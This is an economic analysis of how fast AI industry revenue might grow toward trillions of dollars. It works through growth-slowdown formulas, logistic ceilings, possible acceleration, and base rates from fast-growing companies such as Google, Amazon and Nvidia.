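To raise world growth from 3% to 9% this way, each dollar would have to buy about 20 times as much work as the year before at a 2% share, 2.7 times as much at 6%, or 1.8 times as much at 10%. Steam power's efficiency improved by 3.5% a year at its fastest, which is why steam could reshape British industry over a century without ever adding half a percentage point to annual growth. To be transformative at a similar share, AI would have to keep improving faster than any of these technologies did.

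### What would let AI exceed earlier shares

The usual argument that AI could reach a larger share of GDP than earlier technologies is that it can replace human labor in general, while those technologies were tools that people used. The BIS report makes a version of this argument and adds that AI might eventually produce new ideas without people. Workers receive more than half of GDP in many countries, so a product that could do all their work would have a much larger market than engines or electricity.

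But replacing labor doesn't guarantee high revenue. A person can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower, so Britain's steam engines in 1907 could supply as much muscle power as nearly 100 million people, several times the country's workforce of around 20 million. This power cost 1.9% of GDP because competition among engine makers and coal mines kept its price at a tiny fraction of what human muscle would have cost.

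Low prices could hold down AI's share of GDP in the same way. If AI did all of the world's remote work at a tenth of current wages, and buyers bought no more of it than they do now, AI sellers would receive about 1.7% of world GDP, slightly less than steam's share.

For AI revenue to reach a third or half of GDP, AI would have to take over much physical work as well, and its price would have to stay near the wages it replaced. Scarce computing power or a lack of competition could keep prices high. Customers would also have to keep spending on automated work, despite Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts toward work that is harder to automate.

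Customers would also need enough income to spend. In one of the BIS report's simulations, automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend less of it. Companies eventually stop automating because they can't find enough customers, and growth rises at first but then falls below its historical trend. The simulation shows this outcome is possible, but the report doesn't estimate its probability.

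Wachter and Wachter's model produces much larger shares of GDP than any technology in the historical table. They estimate that AI's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the five technology companies to avoid losing money on their investments. They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of that size in each of two years.

| Further jumps in AI productivity by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | Total addition to GDP |
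|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Even the lowest share is above the 6% that British railways reached. However, the model's AI sector starts at 3% of output because its estimated size is based on all of the five companies' capital spending before the boom, including warehouses and offices. If half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are in the US, their revenue from US customers is only about 0.2% of US GDP.

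The model also adds AI output to the rest of the economy's output at fixed prices, so AI never becomes cheaper relative to other goods as it becomes more productive. This leaves out the process that kept steam's share low. The 2.7 is also only as reliable as the companies' judgment. *The AI investment race* (2026), another BIS study, estimates that competition for a few dominant positions has pushed AI investment about 50% above its efficient level.

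## How the date changes when growth slows

If revenue keeps tripling every year, it will grow from $130 billion to $20 trillion, Erdil's estimate of the world's wage bill for remote work, in 4.6 years. Few forecasters expect growth to stay that fast. According to You and Bye, the natural expectation is that growth will slow as the industry matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% to 30% of today's large technology companies. If revenue tripled in the first year, doubled in the second, grew 50% in the third, and then grew 25% a year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2042, eleven years later than if it kept tripling.

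A simpler way to describe slowing growth is with the slowdown per doubling, d, which is the fraction by which the growth rate falls each time revenue doubles. Revenue grows exponentially if d is zero and in a straight line if d is 50%. Values in between give curves between the two.

### The slowdown formula

As before, R is today's revenue, S is the threshold and g is the growth factor, which now applies only at the start. The waiting time T follows in five steps:

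1. The continuous growth rate starts at ln(g). For revenue that is tripling each year, this is ln 3, or about 1.10.
2. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1 − d.
3. By the time revenue has grown from R to some higher level X, it has doubled log₂(X / R) times. The growth rate is then ln(g) × (X / R)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − d).
4. Multiplying that rate by X gives the revenue added per year at that level. Dividing a small increase in revenue by this amount gives the time the increase takes.
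5. Adding up these times from R to S gives the slowdown formula:

T = ((S / R)^b − 1) / (b × ln(g))

As d approaches zero, this becomes the constant-growth formula. For a slowdown of 30% per doubling, b is 0.515. Revenue has to grow 154-fold to reach $20 trillion, and 154 raised to the power 0.515 is about 13.35, so the wait is

(13.35 − 1) / (0.515 × 1.10) ≈ 21.8 years.

The table starts from $130 billion in late November 2026, with revenue initially tripling each year.

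| Slowdown per doubling | Run rate a year later | Years to $4 trillion | Years to $20 trillion | Date for $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $390 billion | 3.1 | 4.6 | mid-2031 |
| 10% | $359 billion | 4.1 | 6.9 | late 2033 |
| 20% | $333 billion | 5.7 | 11.5 | 2038 |
| 30% | $311 billion | 8.5 | 21.8 | 2048 |
| 50% (linear) | $273 billion | 27 | 139 | 2166 |

A year from now, revenue on the 30% path would be only a fifth below the constant-growth path, but the two paths reach $20 trillion 17 years apart. Revenue on the 10% path would be 8% below constant growth, a gap that one strong or weak month could hide.

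The choice of threshold also affects the date much more when growth slows. If revenue keeps tripling every year, it takes a year and a half to grow from $4 trillion to $20 trillion. With a 30% slowdown, it takes more than 13 years.

A slowdown also raises the revenue needed for a given rise in world growth, which pushes the date back further. On the 30% path, revenue grows by only about $0.7 trillion in the year before it reaches $4 trillion, compared with $2.7 trillion under constant tripling.

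Using the 2.4-fold annual pace since August 2026 makes each wait in the table about a quarter longer, so the 30% path takes 27 years to reach $20 trillion. Using the average pace since the start of 2024, about 4.1-fold a year, the same path takes 17 years.

### The same curves in other fields

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes this family with one equation, in which a quantity's yearly gain is proportional to its current level raised to a power r. In the slowdown formula, r equals 1 − b. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and linear when r is 0. When r is ½, the quantity grows roughly with the square of time, which is a slowdown of 29% per doubling.

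Epidemiologists use the equation to model the early spread of a disease. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated outbreaks with r at 0.96, equivalent to a slowdown of less than 3% per doubling. They fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days of each outbreak and used it to forecast the next 15. The forecasts quickly diverged from the simulated cases.

A slowdown that small would delay the $20 trillion date by only six months, but real epidemics often slow much more. Chowell and Viboud report an average r of about 0.6 for district-level Ebola outbreaks in West Africa, which means a slowdown of 24% per doubling. For the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco, they report values above 0.85, which means a slowdown of less than 10%. Even among processes that people routinely call exponential, the slowdown therefore varies across most of the range that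 matters for AI revenue.

### Erdil's forecast

In April 2025, Erdil thought it most plausible that the growth rate of Nvidia's revenue would fall by about 30% per doubling. He rejected the estimate of seven to eight years implied by a constant growth rate, but he also thought linear growth, which would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, was much too pessimistic. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 20 years, though he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten.

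He expected a slowdown mainly because Nvidia's growth rate was already falling and other industries that grew this fast had slowed as they got larger. His example was internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold after the dot-com boom. A model in which growth slows steadily with each doubling describes that sudden break poorly.

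Erdil also arrived at 20 years by considering the supply of computing power. If chips kept getting cheaper at their recent pace, $10 trillion a year of spending would by then buy about 10²⁶ operations per second. That is roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined, and 25,000 times what Nvidia's data center chips could supply at the end of 2024. He thought it was reasonable to expect AI work to overtake human work in economic importance at that point.

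The 30% slowdown is not quite consistent with the 20-year median. With Nvidia's 2025 revenue and a growth factor of 1.8 to 2.0 as inputs, the slowdown formula gives a wait of more than 30 years for a 30% slowdown. A 20-year wait requires a slowdown of about 22%. The median could still be reasonable, because it also reflected the computing power argument and the chance that growth would not slow at all.

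Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% was "not load-bearing" and that any slowdown at all would lead to multi-decade timelines. But with his own figures, the formula gives 11 years for a 10% slowdown and 18 years for a 20% slowdown. Starting from today's $130 billion, a 10% slowdown gives less than seven years, and it takes a slowdown of about 29% or more to give at least 20 years.

His conclusion therefore depends on a large slowdown, though such slowdowns are common. Investor data in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* show that the growth rates of fast-growing software companies typically fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue growth slowed by a third with each doubling, revenue would take 28 years to reach $20 trillion.

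### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia has so far grown faster than Erdil's intermediate path. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, equivalent to $463 billion a year.

| Path from January 2025 | Annualized revenue in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $297 billion |
| 30% slowdown per doubling | about $380 billion |
| Constant growth, reaching $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years | $450 billion to $530 billion |
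| Actual | $463 billion |

After seven quarters, revenue is still within the range of the path Erdil considered unrealistic. If revenue keeps growing at its average rate over those quarters, about 1.85-fold a year, it will reach $20 trillion around the end of 2032.

Growth has been uneven, though. Nvidia's revenue rose 114% in the fiscal year ending in January 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and 65% in the next one, but its October 2026 quarter was 103% above the same quarter a year earlier. Because the growth rate fell and then rose again, one slow year would have been a poor basis for choosing a value of d. Nvidia expects growth to slow to about 75% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

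Erdil now expects automation somewhat sooner. In the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast with Erdil and Kokotajlo, Patel (2026) gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, about five years earlier than the median Erdil gave in 2025 for the automation of remote work. If the two milestones are the same, 2040 corresponds to a slowdown of about 23% per doubling from today's $130 billion. If "full automation" also includes physical work, his view has changed by more than five years.

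### S-curves and their ceilings

On all the paths so far, revenue eventually reaches any threshold, even if it takes centuries. An S-curve instead levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling K the quantity has already reached:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − X / K)

The slowdown is hard to detect at first. As revenue doubles from 1% to 2% of the ceiling, the growth rate falls by only 1%. It falls by 11% as revenue goes from 10% to 20% of the ceiling, and by a third from 25% to 50%. A forecaster who measured the slowdown early and assumed it would stay constant would miss nearly all of the later slowdown.

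For the same reason, early data provide very little information about the ceiling. The next table compares two logistic curves that start at $2 billion, close to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at the start of 2024. One has a ceiling of $1 trillion and initially grows 3.1-fold a year, while the other has a ceiling of $20 trillion and initially grows 3-fold a year.

| Year | Revenue with a $1 trillion ceiling | Revenue with a $20 trillion ceiling |
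|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 | $6.2 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2 | $18.9 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 3 | $56 billion | $54 billion |
| 4 | $156 billion | $161 billion |
| 5 | $365 billion | $474 billion |
| 6 | $640 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 8 | $945 billion | $7.9 trillion |

The curves stay within about 5% of each other for four years, although one ceiling is 20 times as high as the other, because the curve with the lower ceiling grows slightly faster at first. If revenue figures are uncertain by 5%, a forecaster could not tell the curves apart until the fifth year, when revenue on the lower one is already more than a third of the way to its ceiling.

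In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) simulated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors, and had standard software estimate the ceiling. With data only from the first half of the curve, the software failed to find an answer. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, its estimates over repeated trials still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

Cook's test is harder than the revenue problem in one respect. His errors were about 5% of the ceiling, which is larger than the earliest values, while errors in revenue figures are usually proportional to revenue. But more data would not fully solve the problem, since a reader who repeated the exercise with 10,000 early points could estimate the growth rate well but not the ceiling.

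*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data extend beyond the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs tend to make the curve level off as early and as low as the data allow. It recommends favoring the fit with the highest ceiling. An S-curve fitted to AI revenue after the slower growth of autumn 2026 could easily be biased toward leveling off too early and too low.

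The ceiling has little effect on the date unless it is close to or below the $20 trillion threshold. If revenue is now tripling each year and its ceiling is $40 trillion, it will reach the threshold in 5.2 years, only seven months later than with no ceiling. A ceiling of $22 trillion gives 6.7 years. With a ceiling of $20 trillion or less, revenue never exceeds the threshold. The forecast therefore depends on how much customers would eventually spend, which forecasters can't yet infer from revenue growth alone. New capabilities could also raise the ceiling, so that one S-curve follows another.

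### Faster-than-exponential growth

Growth could also speed up. If AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Revenue could have a similar effect by paying for the computing power to train and run better models, which then earn more revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models both possibilities and notes that higher economic output could pay for more computing power and data, which might relieve the bottlenecks on AI research. AI agents could also speed up adoption by helping businesses reorganize around them.

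A negative d in the slowdown formula represents acceleration. If the growth rate rose by 10% with each doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion in 3.3 years instead of 4.6, or 1.3 years sooner. If it fell by 10% with each doubling, the date would be 2.3 years later, so errors in the two directions don't cancel out.

If the growth rate keeps rising by a fixed fraction per doubling, revenue follows a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In the 10% example, this happens after 6.6 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but notes that a hyperbola can describe a long period before growth reaches some limit.

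Ord also shows that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite at a finite date. This happens, for example, when its yearly gain is proportional to its level times the logarithm of that level. Its growth rate then rises steadily.

The outcome depends partly on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time, and finds that infinite growth requires it to shrink rapidly toward zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a model in which any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents growth from becoming infinite, though growth can still be faster than exponential. The revenue loop has long delays because companies have to build data centers, train models and persuade customers to change how they work.

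The best current evidence for acceleration comes from AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027.

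Erdil is more skeptical that software alone can sustain such a loop. He argues that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code, and that experiments need computing power and data that extra AI researchers alone cannot supply. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power. On the podcast he gave a broadly similar event a 10% to 20% chance within three years. He finds a loop through the whole economy more plausible, but expects it to start only after AI has automated much of the economy.

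*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also allows for hyperbolic growth but notes that frictions in finite systems usually turn it into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite.

### What acceleration would look like in revenue data

On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, while accelerating growth curves upward because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Combined OpenAI and Anthropic revenue accelerated in this way from the start of 2024 to August 2026, with the growth rate rising by about 16% per doubling.

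A forecaster who extended that pattern in August would have projected $20 trillion around the start of 2028 and infinite revenue later that year. The projected run rate for late November was about $190 billion, but the actual figure was about $130 billion.

This kind of extrapolation has failed before. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had a much longer record than we have for AI revenue, but population growth began to slow within about a decade.

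Acceleration also takes time to distinguish from steady growth. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell whether they are arriving at a constant or a rising rate. Using their illustrative values, the formula gives about 29 improvements when each is 10% and the chance of error is 5%. In that example, capability doubles about every four and a half months at first and becomes infinite after about 17 months on average. The 29 improvements take about 11 of those months to arrive, even though the observer sees each one as it happens and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be, which is far more precise information than revenue data provide.

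Measuring the cause of a feedback loop can reveal it sooner. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) models a leading company's revenue as a function of AI capability instead of time. It finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which was rising by about 15 points a year. If a feedback loop in AI research doubled that pace, the same relationship would imply that revenue grows a hundredfold a year. Its authors did not expect even tenfold annual growth to last, and assumed five- to sevenfold for Anthropic.

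Anthropic's run rate grew more slowly after July, despite faster research progress. That progress may not yet have reached the products customers buy, or revenue may depend less on capability than their past relationship suggests.

Several successive doublings of combined revenue, each faster than the last, would be persuasive evidence of acceleration if no single new product explained them. If the growth rate rose by 10% per doubling from today's assumed tripling each year, the next three doublings would take about 7.2, 6.6 and 6.0 months. Revenue would pass $1 trillion in summer 2028, before all three were complete. Revenue doubled about every four months at the average pace from January to August 2026, but at the pace since then it doubles about every nine and a half months.

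## How quickly fast-growing companies and industries have slowed

Forecasters cannot yet tell from AI revenue figures how quickly growth will slow, so they look at other fast-growing companies. Nearly all of those companies slowed sharply long before they were as large as OpenAI and Anthropic are now. Both AI companies have already grown faster than forecasters would have predicted from this record, so forecasters have to decide how much to rely on it.

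### Growth rates by company size

A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of comparable cases, called a reference class. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) gives base rates of sales growth for the world's 1,000 most valuable public companies from 1950 to 2015. The table shows inflation-adjusted growth for five of the book's size classes.

| Starting annual sales (2015 dollars) | Median annual growth over 5 years | Share growing more than 45% in 1 year | More than 45% a year for 3 years | More than 45% a year for 5 years |
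|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 11.2% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| $1.25 billion to $2 billion | 5.7% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| More than $50 billion | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Revenue that triples every year grows 200% a year, far above the 45% threshold. The figures are also slightly too favorable, because they cover only companies that survived each period. About half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing, mostly through mergers and acquisitions.

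Mauboussin used the example of Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped in February 2015 to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, starting from about $6 billion. No company of that size had grown by even 45% a year for ten years. Musk's goal implied sales of about $350 billion in 2025, but Tesla's revenue that year was about $95 billion. Tesla missed the goal, as the base rate suggested it would, but it still grew about 28% a year after inflation, which fewer than 1% of companies in its size class had done.

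Base rates can also go out of date. In Mauboussin's data, the share of companies with more than $50 billion in sales that grew faster than 20% a year for ten years rounds to zero. Amazon has since done it, with annual sales growing from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, or about 21% a year after inflation.

### How long fast growth lasts

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, tested whether companies that grow quickly in one year tend to do so again. They followed US public companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year, and counted how many beat the median growth rate several years in a row.

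If each year's growth were independent, 3.1% of companies would beat the median for sales growth five years running, but 6.3% actually did. Over ten years, the expected share was 0.1% and the actual share was 0.9%. Among technology companies, 8.5% beat the median for five years and 1.7% for ten.

Fast sales growth persists, but only moderately. Among companies that had beaten median sales growth for five years in a row, about 63% did so again in the sixth, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For technology companies, the figure was about 69%. Profit growth showed no persistence. Only 3.0% of companies beat the median for five years in a row, almost exactly the share expected by chance. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies can prolong sales growth by cutting prices or expanding into new markets, while competition reduces their profits.

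Growing faster than the median company is much easier than tripling sales. In an average year, only 2% of the companies increased sales by more than about 122%. However, Chan and colleagues measured sales per share, which understates the growth of companies that issue new shares to pay for expansion, as AI companies do.

### OpenAI's forecast against the base rates

In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compared this projection with nearly 18,900 five-year periods in which US public companies started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales. The average growth rate was 7.0% a year, and no company had come close to 108%.

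The projection was about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, but this exaggerates how unlikely it was, because very fast growth is more common than a normal distribution implies. For example, about one company in a thousand grew 55% to 60% a year, whereas a normal distribution predicts practically none.

A count of zero also can't be used directly as a probability. If a forecaster starts by giving an event no chance at all, no later evidence can raise the estimate. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two common fixes for a sample of N cases with no successes:

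- 3 / N, which gives 0.016% here
- 1 / (N + 2), which gives 0.005%

Both estimates count every five-year period as a separate case, but the same company appears many times in overlapping periods. Using the number of different companies, 2,229, as the sample size raises the odds to 0.13% and 0.04%, which are about eight times higher but still very low.

In OpenAI's favor, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and seven years for the internet, and OpenAI's revenue grew about 250% in 2025. Mauboussin and Callahan note that many users pay nothing. They also tested a later projection that revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. That required 73% annual growth, which no company starting with more than $6.5 billion in sales had achieved either.

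Nvidia is now close to doing so. Its revenue was $26.9 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2022. If its quarterly revenue rose steadily from $68 billion to $116 billion between January and October 2026 and then stays level, it will take in about $410 billion in the year ending in January 2027. Its revenue would then have grown about 72% a year for five years. But Nvidia's growth comes from the same AI boom, so it isn't an independent precedent for OpenAI.

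One strong year has made OpenAI's own projection easier to reach. The projection previously required growth that no company had achieved. From a run rate of about $50 billion, OpenAI now needs to grow around 50% a year to take in $145 billion in 2029. In Mauboussin's older data, about 0.3% of companies with more than $25 billion in sales grew faster than 45% a year for three years.

Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) argues that companies built on software and other intangible assets have shown they can grow quickly, but that its sample already covers many disruptive inventions since 1950. It adds that most of the companies whose sales grew fastest did so by buying other companies, which makes OpenAI's mostly internal growth even rarer.

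### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Unlike the base rates, the next table shows how growth changed as individual companies got larger. It gives each company's growth in the year after it first passed each revenue level, based on annual revenue from company reports. Nvidia's and Zoom's fiscal years end in January, so the table assigns them to the previous calendar year.

| Company | First year above $1 billion | Growth the next year | First year above $10 billion | Growth the next year | First year above $100 billion | Growth the next year |
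|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2003 | 118% | 2006 | 56% | 2017 | 23% |
| Facebook | 2010 | 88% | 2014 | 44% | 2021 | −1% |
| Amazon | 1999 | 68% | 2006 | 39% | 2015 | 27% |
| Nvidia | 2001 | 39% | 2018 | −7% | 2024 | 65% |
| Zoom | 2020 | 55% | not reached | | not reached | |
| Moderna | 2021 | 4% | 2021 | 4% | not reached | |

Revenue growth at Google, Facebook and Amazon slowed at each stage between $1 billion and $100 billion in revenue. With each doubling of revenue, the growth rate fell by about 12% at Amazon, 19% at Google and 25% at Facebook. The Facebook figure uses average growth from 2021 to 2024 because 2022 was unusually weak. Amazon's revenue still grew 17% in the first quarter of 2026, to $181.5 billion, according to TipRanks' *Weight of Change*.

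These slowdowns are much milder than those in data from the investment firm ICONIQ, where fast-growing software companies' growth rates fell by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue past $50 million. The difference is partly due to selection. Google, Facebook and Amazon are on the list because they reached $100 billion, and a company whose growth halved with every doubling would almost never reach that size. The Decoder, citing Epoch AI, notes that many companies that quickly reached $10 billion, such as Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, have never passed $40 billion.

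The forecast depends heavily on which of the two patterns AI revenue follows. If revenue is tripling each year and slows as Amazon's did, it will reach Erdil's $20 trillion in mid-2034. If it slows as Google's did, it will get there in late 2037, and if it slows as Facebook's did, in 2042. If growth slows by a third per doubling, the mildest slowdown in the ICONIQ data, it will get there at the end of 2054.

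### Temporary surges in demand

Zoom and Moderna grew very quickly for a short time because the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly created demand for video calls and vaccines. Zoom's revenue more than quadrupled in its fiscal year ending in January 2021, to $2.7 billion. It grew 55% the next year, then 7%, then 3%. Moderna's revenue jumped from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, stayed near that level for a year, and then fell to about $3 billion by 2024.

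Zoom kept most of its new revenue because customers continued paying for subscriptions, but it had little room to grow once most people who needed video calls had them. Moderna lost most of its revenue because governments bought far fewer vaccines. In both cases, the cause of the surge was visible at the time and likely to end.

No comparable outside event explains the growth in AI revenue, which has also lasted much longer. But a successful new product can produce a similar one-time rise, as ChatGPT did for OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's growth then slowed the next year. Revenue from coding agents could likewise level off without falling. You and Bye describe this kind of growth as a series of stacked S-curves, which continues only while new curves keep starting.

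### Internet companies after 2000

The growth records of individual companies can't show how large a whole industry might become, because new companies can keep an industry growing after the first ones slow down. Erdil's example of an industry is internet companies, whose worldwide revenue rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000.

If that revenue had kept doubling each year, it would have matched the size of the world economy at the time, about $34 trillion, within five and a half years. It is still below $10 trillion today. Erdil counts about ten doublings in the 1990s and at most two since then after inflation. A total close to $10 trillion would imply nearly three, but growth slowed sharply either way. Even at $10 trillion, revenue would have grown by only about 11% a year since 2000.

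Much of the spending in 2000 depended on investors' money, and companies had built far more network capacity than their customers needed. Declining interest in the internet contributed little to the slowdown, since the number of users kept rising and Google and Facebook grew large after the dot-com crash.

The comparison with AI is loose, though, because $800 billion must include much more than internet services. Amazon and Yahoo together took in only about $4 billion in 2000, so the total presumably covers equipment, network access or goods ordered online. The closest AI equivalent would be the combined revenue of chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, which has grown more slowly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

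### How far OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown these patterns

The two companies' combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, to $6.5 billion. The table projects that run rate from the start of 2025 to late November 2026, using three of the patterns above.

| Assumption from the start of 2025 | Combined run rate in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth rate falls by a third per doubling, as at software companies | $20 billion |
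| Growth rate falls by 19% per doubling, as at Google | $28 billion |
| Revenue keeps growing 3.1-fold a year | $57 billion |
| Actual | about $130 billion |

After less than two years, a forecast that assumed growth would slow as it had at software companies would have been less than a sixth of actual revenue. Even a forecast that assumed no slowdown would have been less than half of it.

The two companies' combined run rate took about 16 months to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion. The same growth in annual revenue took Nvidia six years, Facebook seven, Amazon nine and Google eleven. Anthropic's run rate grew about 16-fold in a year, from $4 billion in July 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Anthropic had told investors to expect just over $50 billion by then. The July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI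 to Wall Street*.

Some cautious forecasts have failed, but the one in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* could still prove correct. The forecast was a 90% interval of $10 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2027. OpenAI would have to nearly triple its run rate during that year to exceed the top of the range.

### Signs of slowing in late 2026

Combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about fivefold in the first eleven months of 2026, so growth did not slow from one year to the next. It slowed only within 2026, when the annualized growth factor fell from 7.5 before August to about 2.4 afterward. This drop of about half per doubling of revenue is at the steep end of the range for software companies.

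If growth kept slowing that quickly, revenue would take more than a century to reach $20 trillion. But this estimate compares one unusually fast period with a slower one of about three months, so it is weak evidence about the long-term slowdown. Growth may have slowed partly because the surge that coding agents caused ended.

OpenAI's growth also appeared to be slowing earlier in the year, but it recovered. In April, Semafor reported that the company's run rate of about $25 billion implied growth of only 19% for the whole of 2026. By the end of September, the run rate was about $50 billion. The flat run rate in October and November could also be a pause between products.

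Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's weak third quarter on problems that include the way its Fable model retains customers' data. These problems affect Anthropic's share of the market more than the market's size. Anthropic's rebound in October fits that explanation, though OpenAI's revenue stagnated that month, so the two companies' combined revenue grew more slowly than Anthropic's.

Investors seem to take signs of slower growth seriously. The Nasdaq stock index fell 1.25% on a report that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion instead of about $68 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Shares in Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, which have large contracts with AI developers, fell by more.

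Anthropic's filing warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply, but as Ehsan points out, it contains no revenue forecast, so the warning doesn't indicate when or by how much. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose anything that might disappoint investors, and many fast-growing ones include a similar warning. Google told investors to expect slower growth when it filed to go public in 2004. Its growth slowed from 118% that year to 92% in 2005 and 73% in 2006, but its revenue still more than tripled from 2004 to 2006.

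Anthropic's warning is therefore good evidence that its growth will slow from ninefold in ten months, which almost nobody doubted, but it does little to show whether growth will settle at threefold a year or at 30% a year.

### Choosing a reference class

Mauboussin advises forecasters to choose a reference class large enough to give reliable statistics but narrow enough to resemble the case they are forecasting. These aims conflict for AI because the large samples consist mostly of older companies in slow-growing industries, while the closest matches, such as Google or the internet industry, are single cases.

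The next table gives the date each class implies for revenue reaching $20 trillion, starting from $130 billion. The rows for software and for Google, Facebook and Amazon assume that revenue is initially tripling each year.

| Reference class | Growth it implies | Date for $20 trillion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with sales above $50 billion | at most 20% a year | 2054 or later | mostly mature companies |
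| Fast-growing software companies | slows by a third to a half per doubling | end of 2054 to 2166 | far smaller companies |
| Google, Facebook and Amazon | slows by 12% to 25% per doubling | 2034 to 2042 | chosen because they succeeded |
| Internet industry after 2000 | about 11% a year | 2070s | one case, loosely defined |
| OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 | about fourfold a year | mid-2030 | assumes the trend continues |

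Even the dates in the first row are optimistic, because they assume that a company could keep growing 20% a year for nearly three decades. The largest companies today, Amazon and Walmart, have annual sales of a little over $700 billion. No company has ever reached $1 trillion, so a strict reading of company base rates implies that none will ever reach $20 trillion or the size of the world economy.

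The lack of a precedent isn't very informative, because every record was unprecedented until someone broke it. An industry could also reach $20 trillion in revenue through twenty companies with $1 trillion each, although each would still need more revenue than any company has ever had.

The reference class is changing too. In its 2025 benchmarks, ICONIQ found that companies built around AI were reaching revenue milestones faster than older software companies had. A sample of AI companies would probably show a milder slowdown, but these companies are all young and depend on the same technology, so they could all slow at once.

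### Weighing base rates against a broken record

Mauboussin offers a formula for combining a base rate with the record of a particular case:

estimate = average + shrinkage factor × (observed result − average)

A shrinkage factor of 0 means relying entirely on the base rate, and 1 means relying entirely on the case itself. The factor should be high when past results are a good guide to future ones and low when luck plays a large part.

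To apply this to AI revenue, suppose that 1% of large companies triple their revenue in a given year, which is probably generous. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate has at least tripled in each of the past three years. If a forecaster treats the base rate as worth m years of evidence, the shrinkage factor is 3 / (m + 3), and the chance that revenue triples again next year is

(0.01 × m + 3) / (m + 3).

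If revenue triples again, the forecaster adds that year to the record and repeats the calculation to find the chance of a longer run.

| Weight of the base rate | Triples next year | Triples for 3 years, to $3.5 trillion | Triples for 5 years, to $32 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60% | 29% | 17% |
| 8 years | 28% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 14 years | 18% | 1% | 0.1% |

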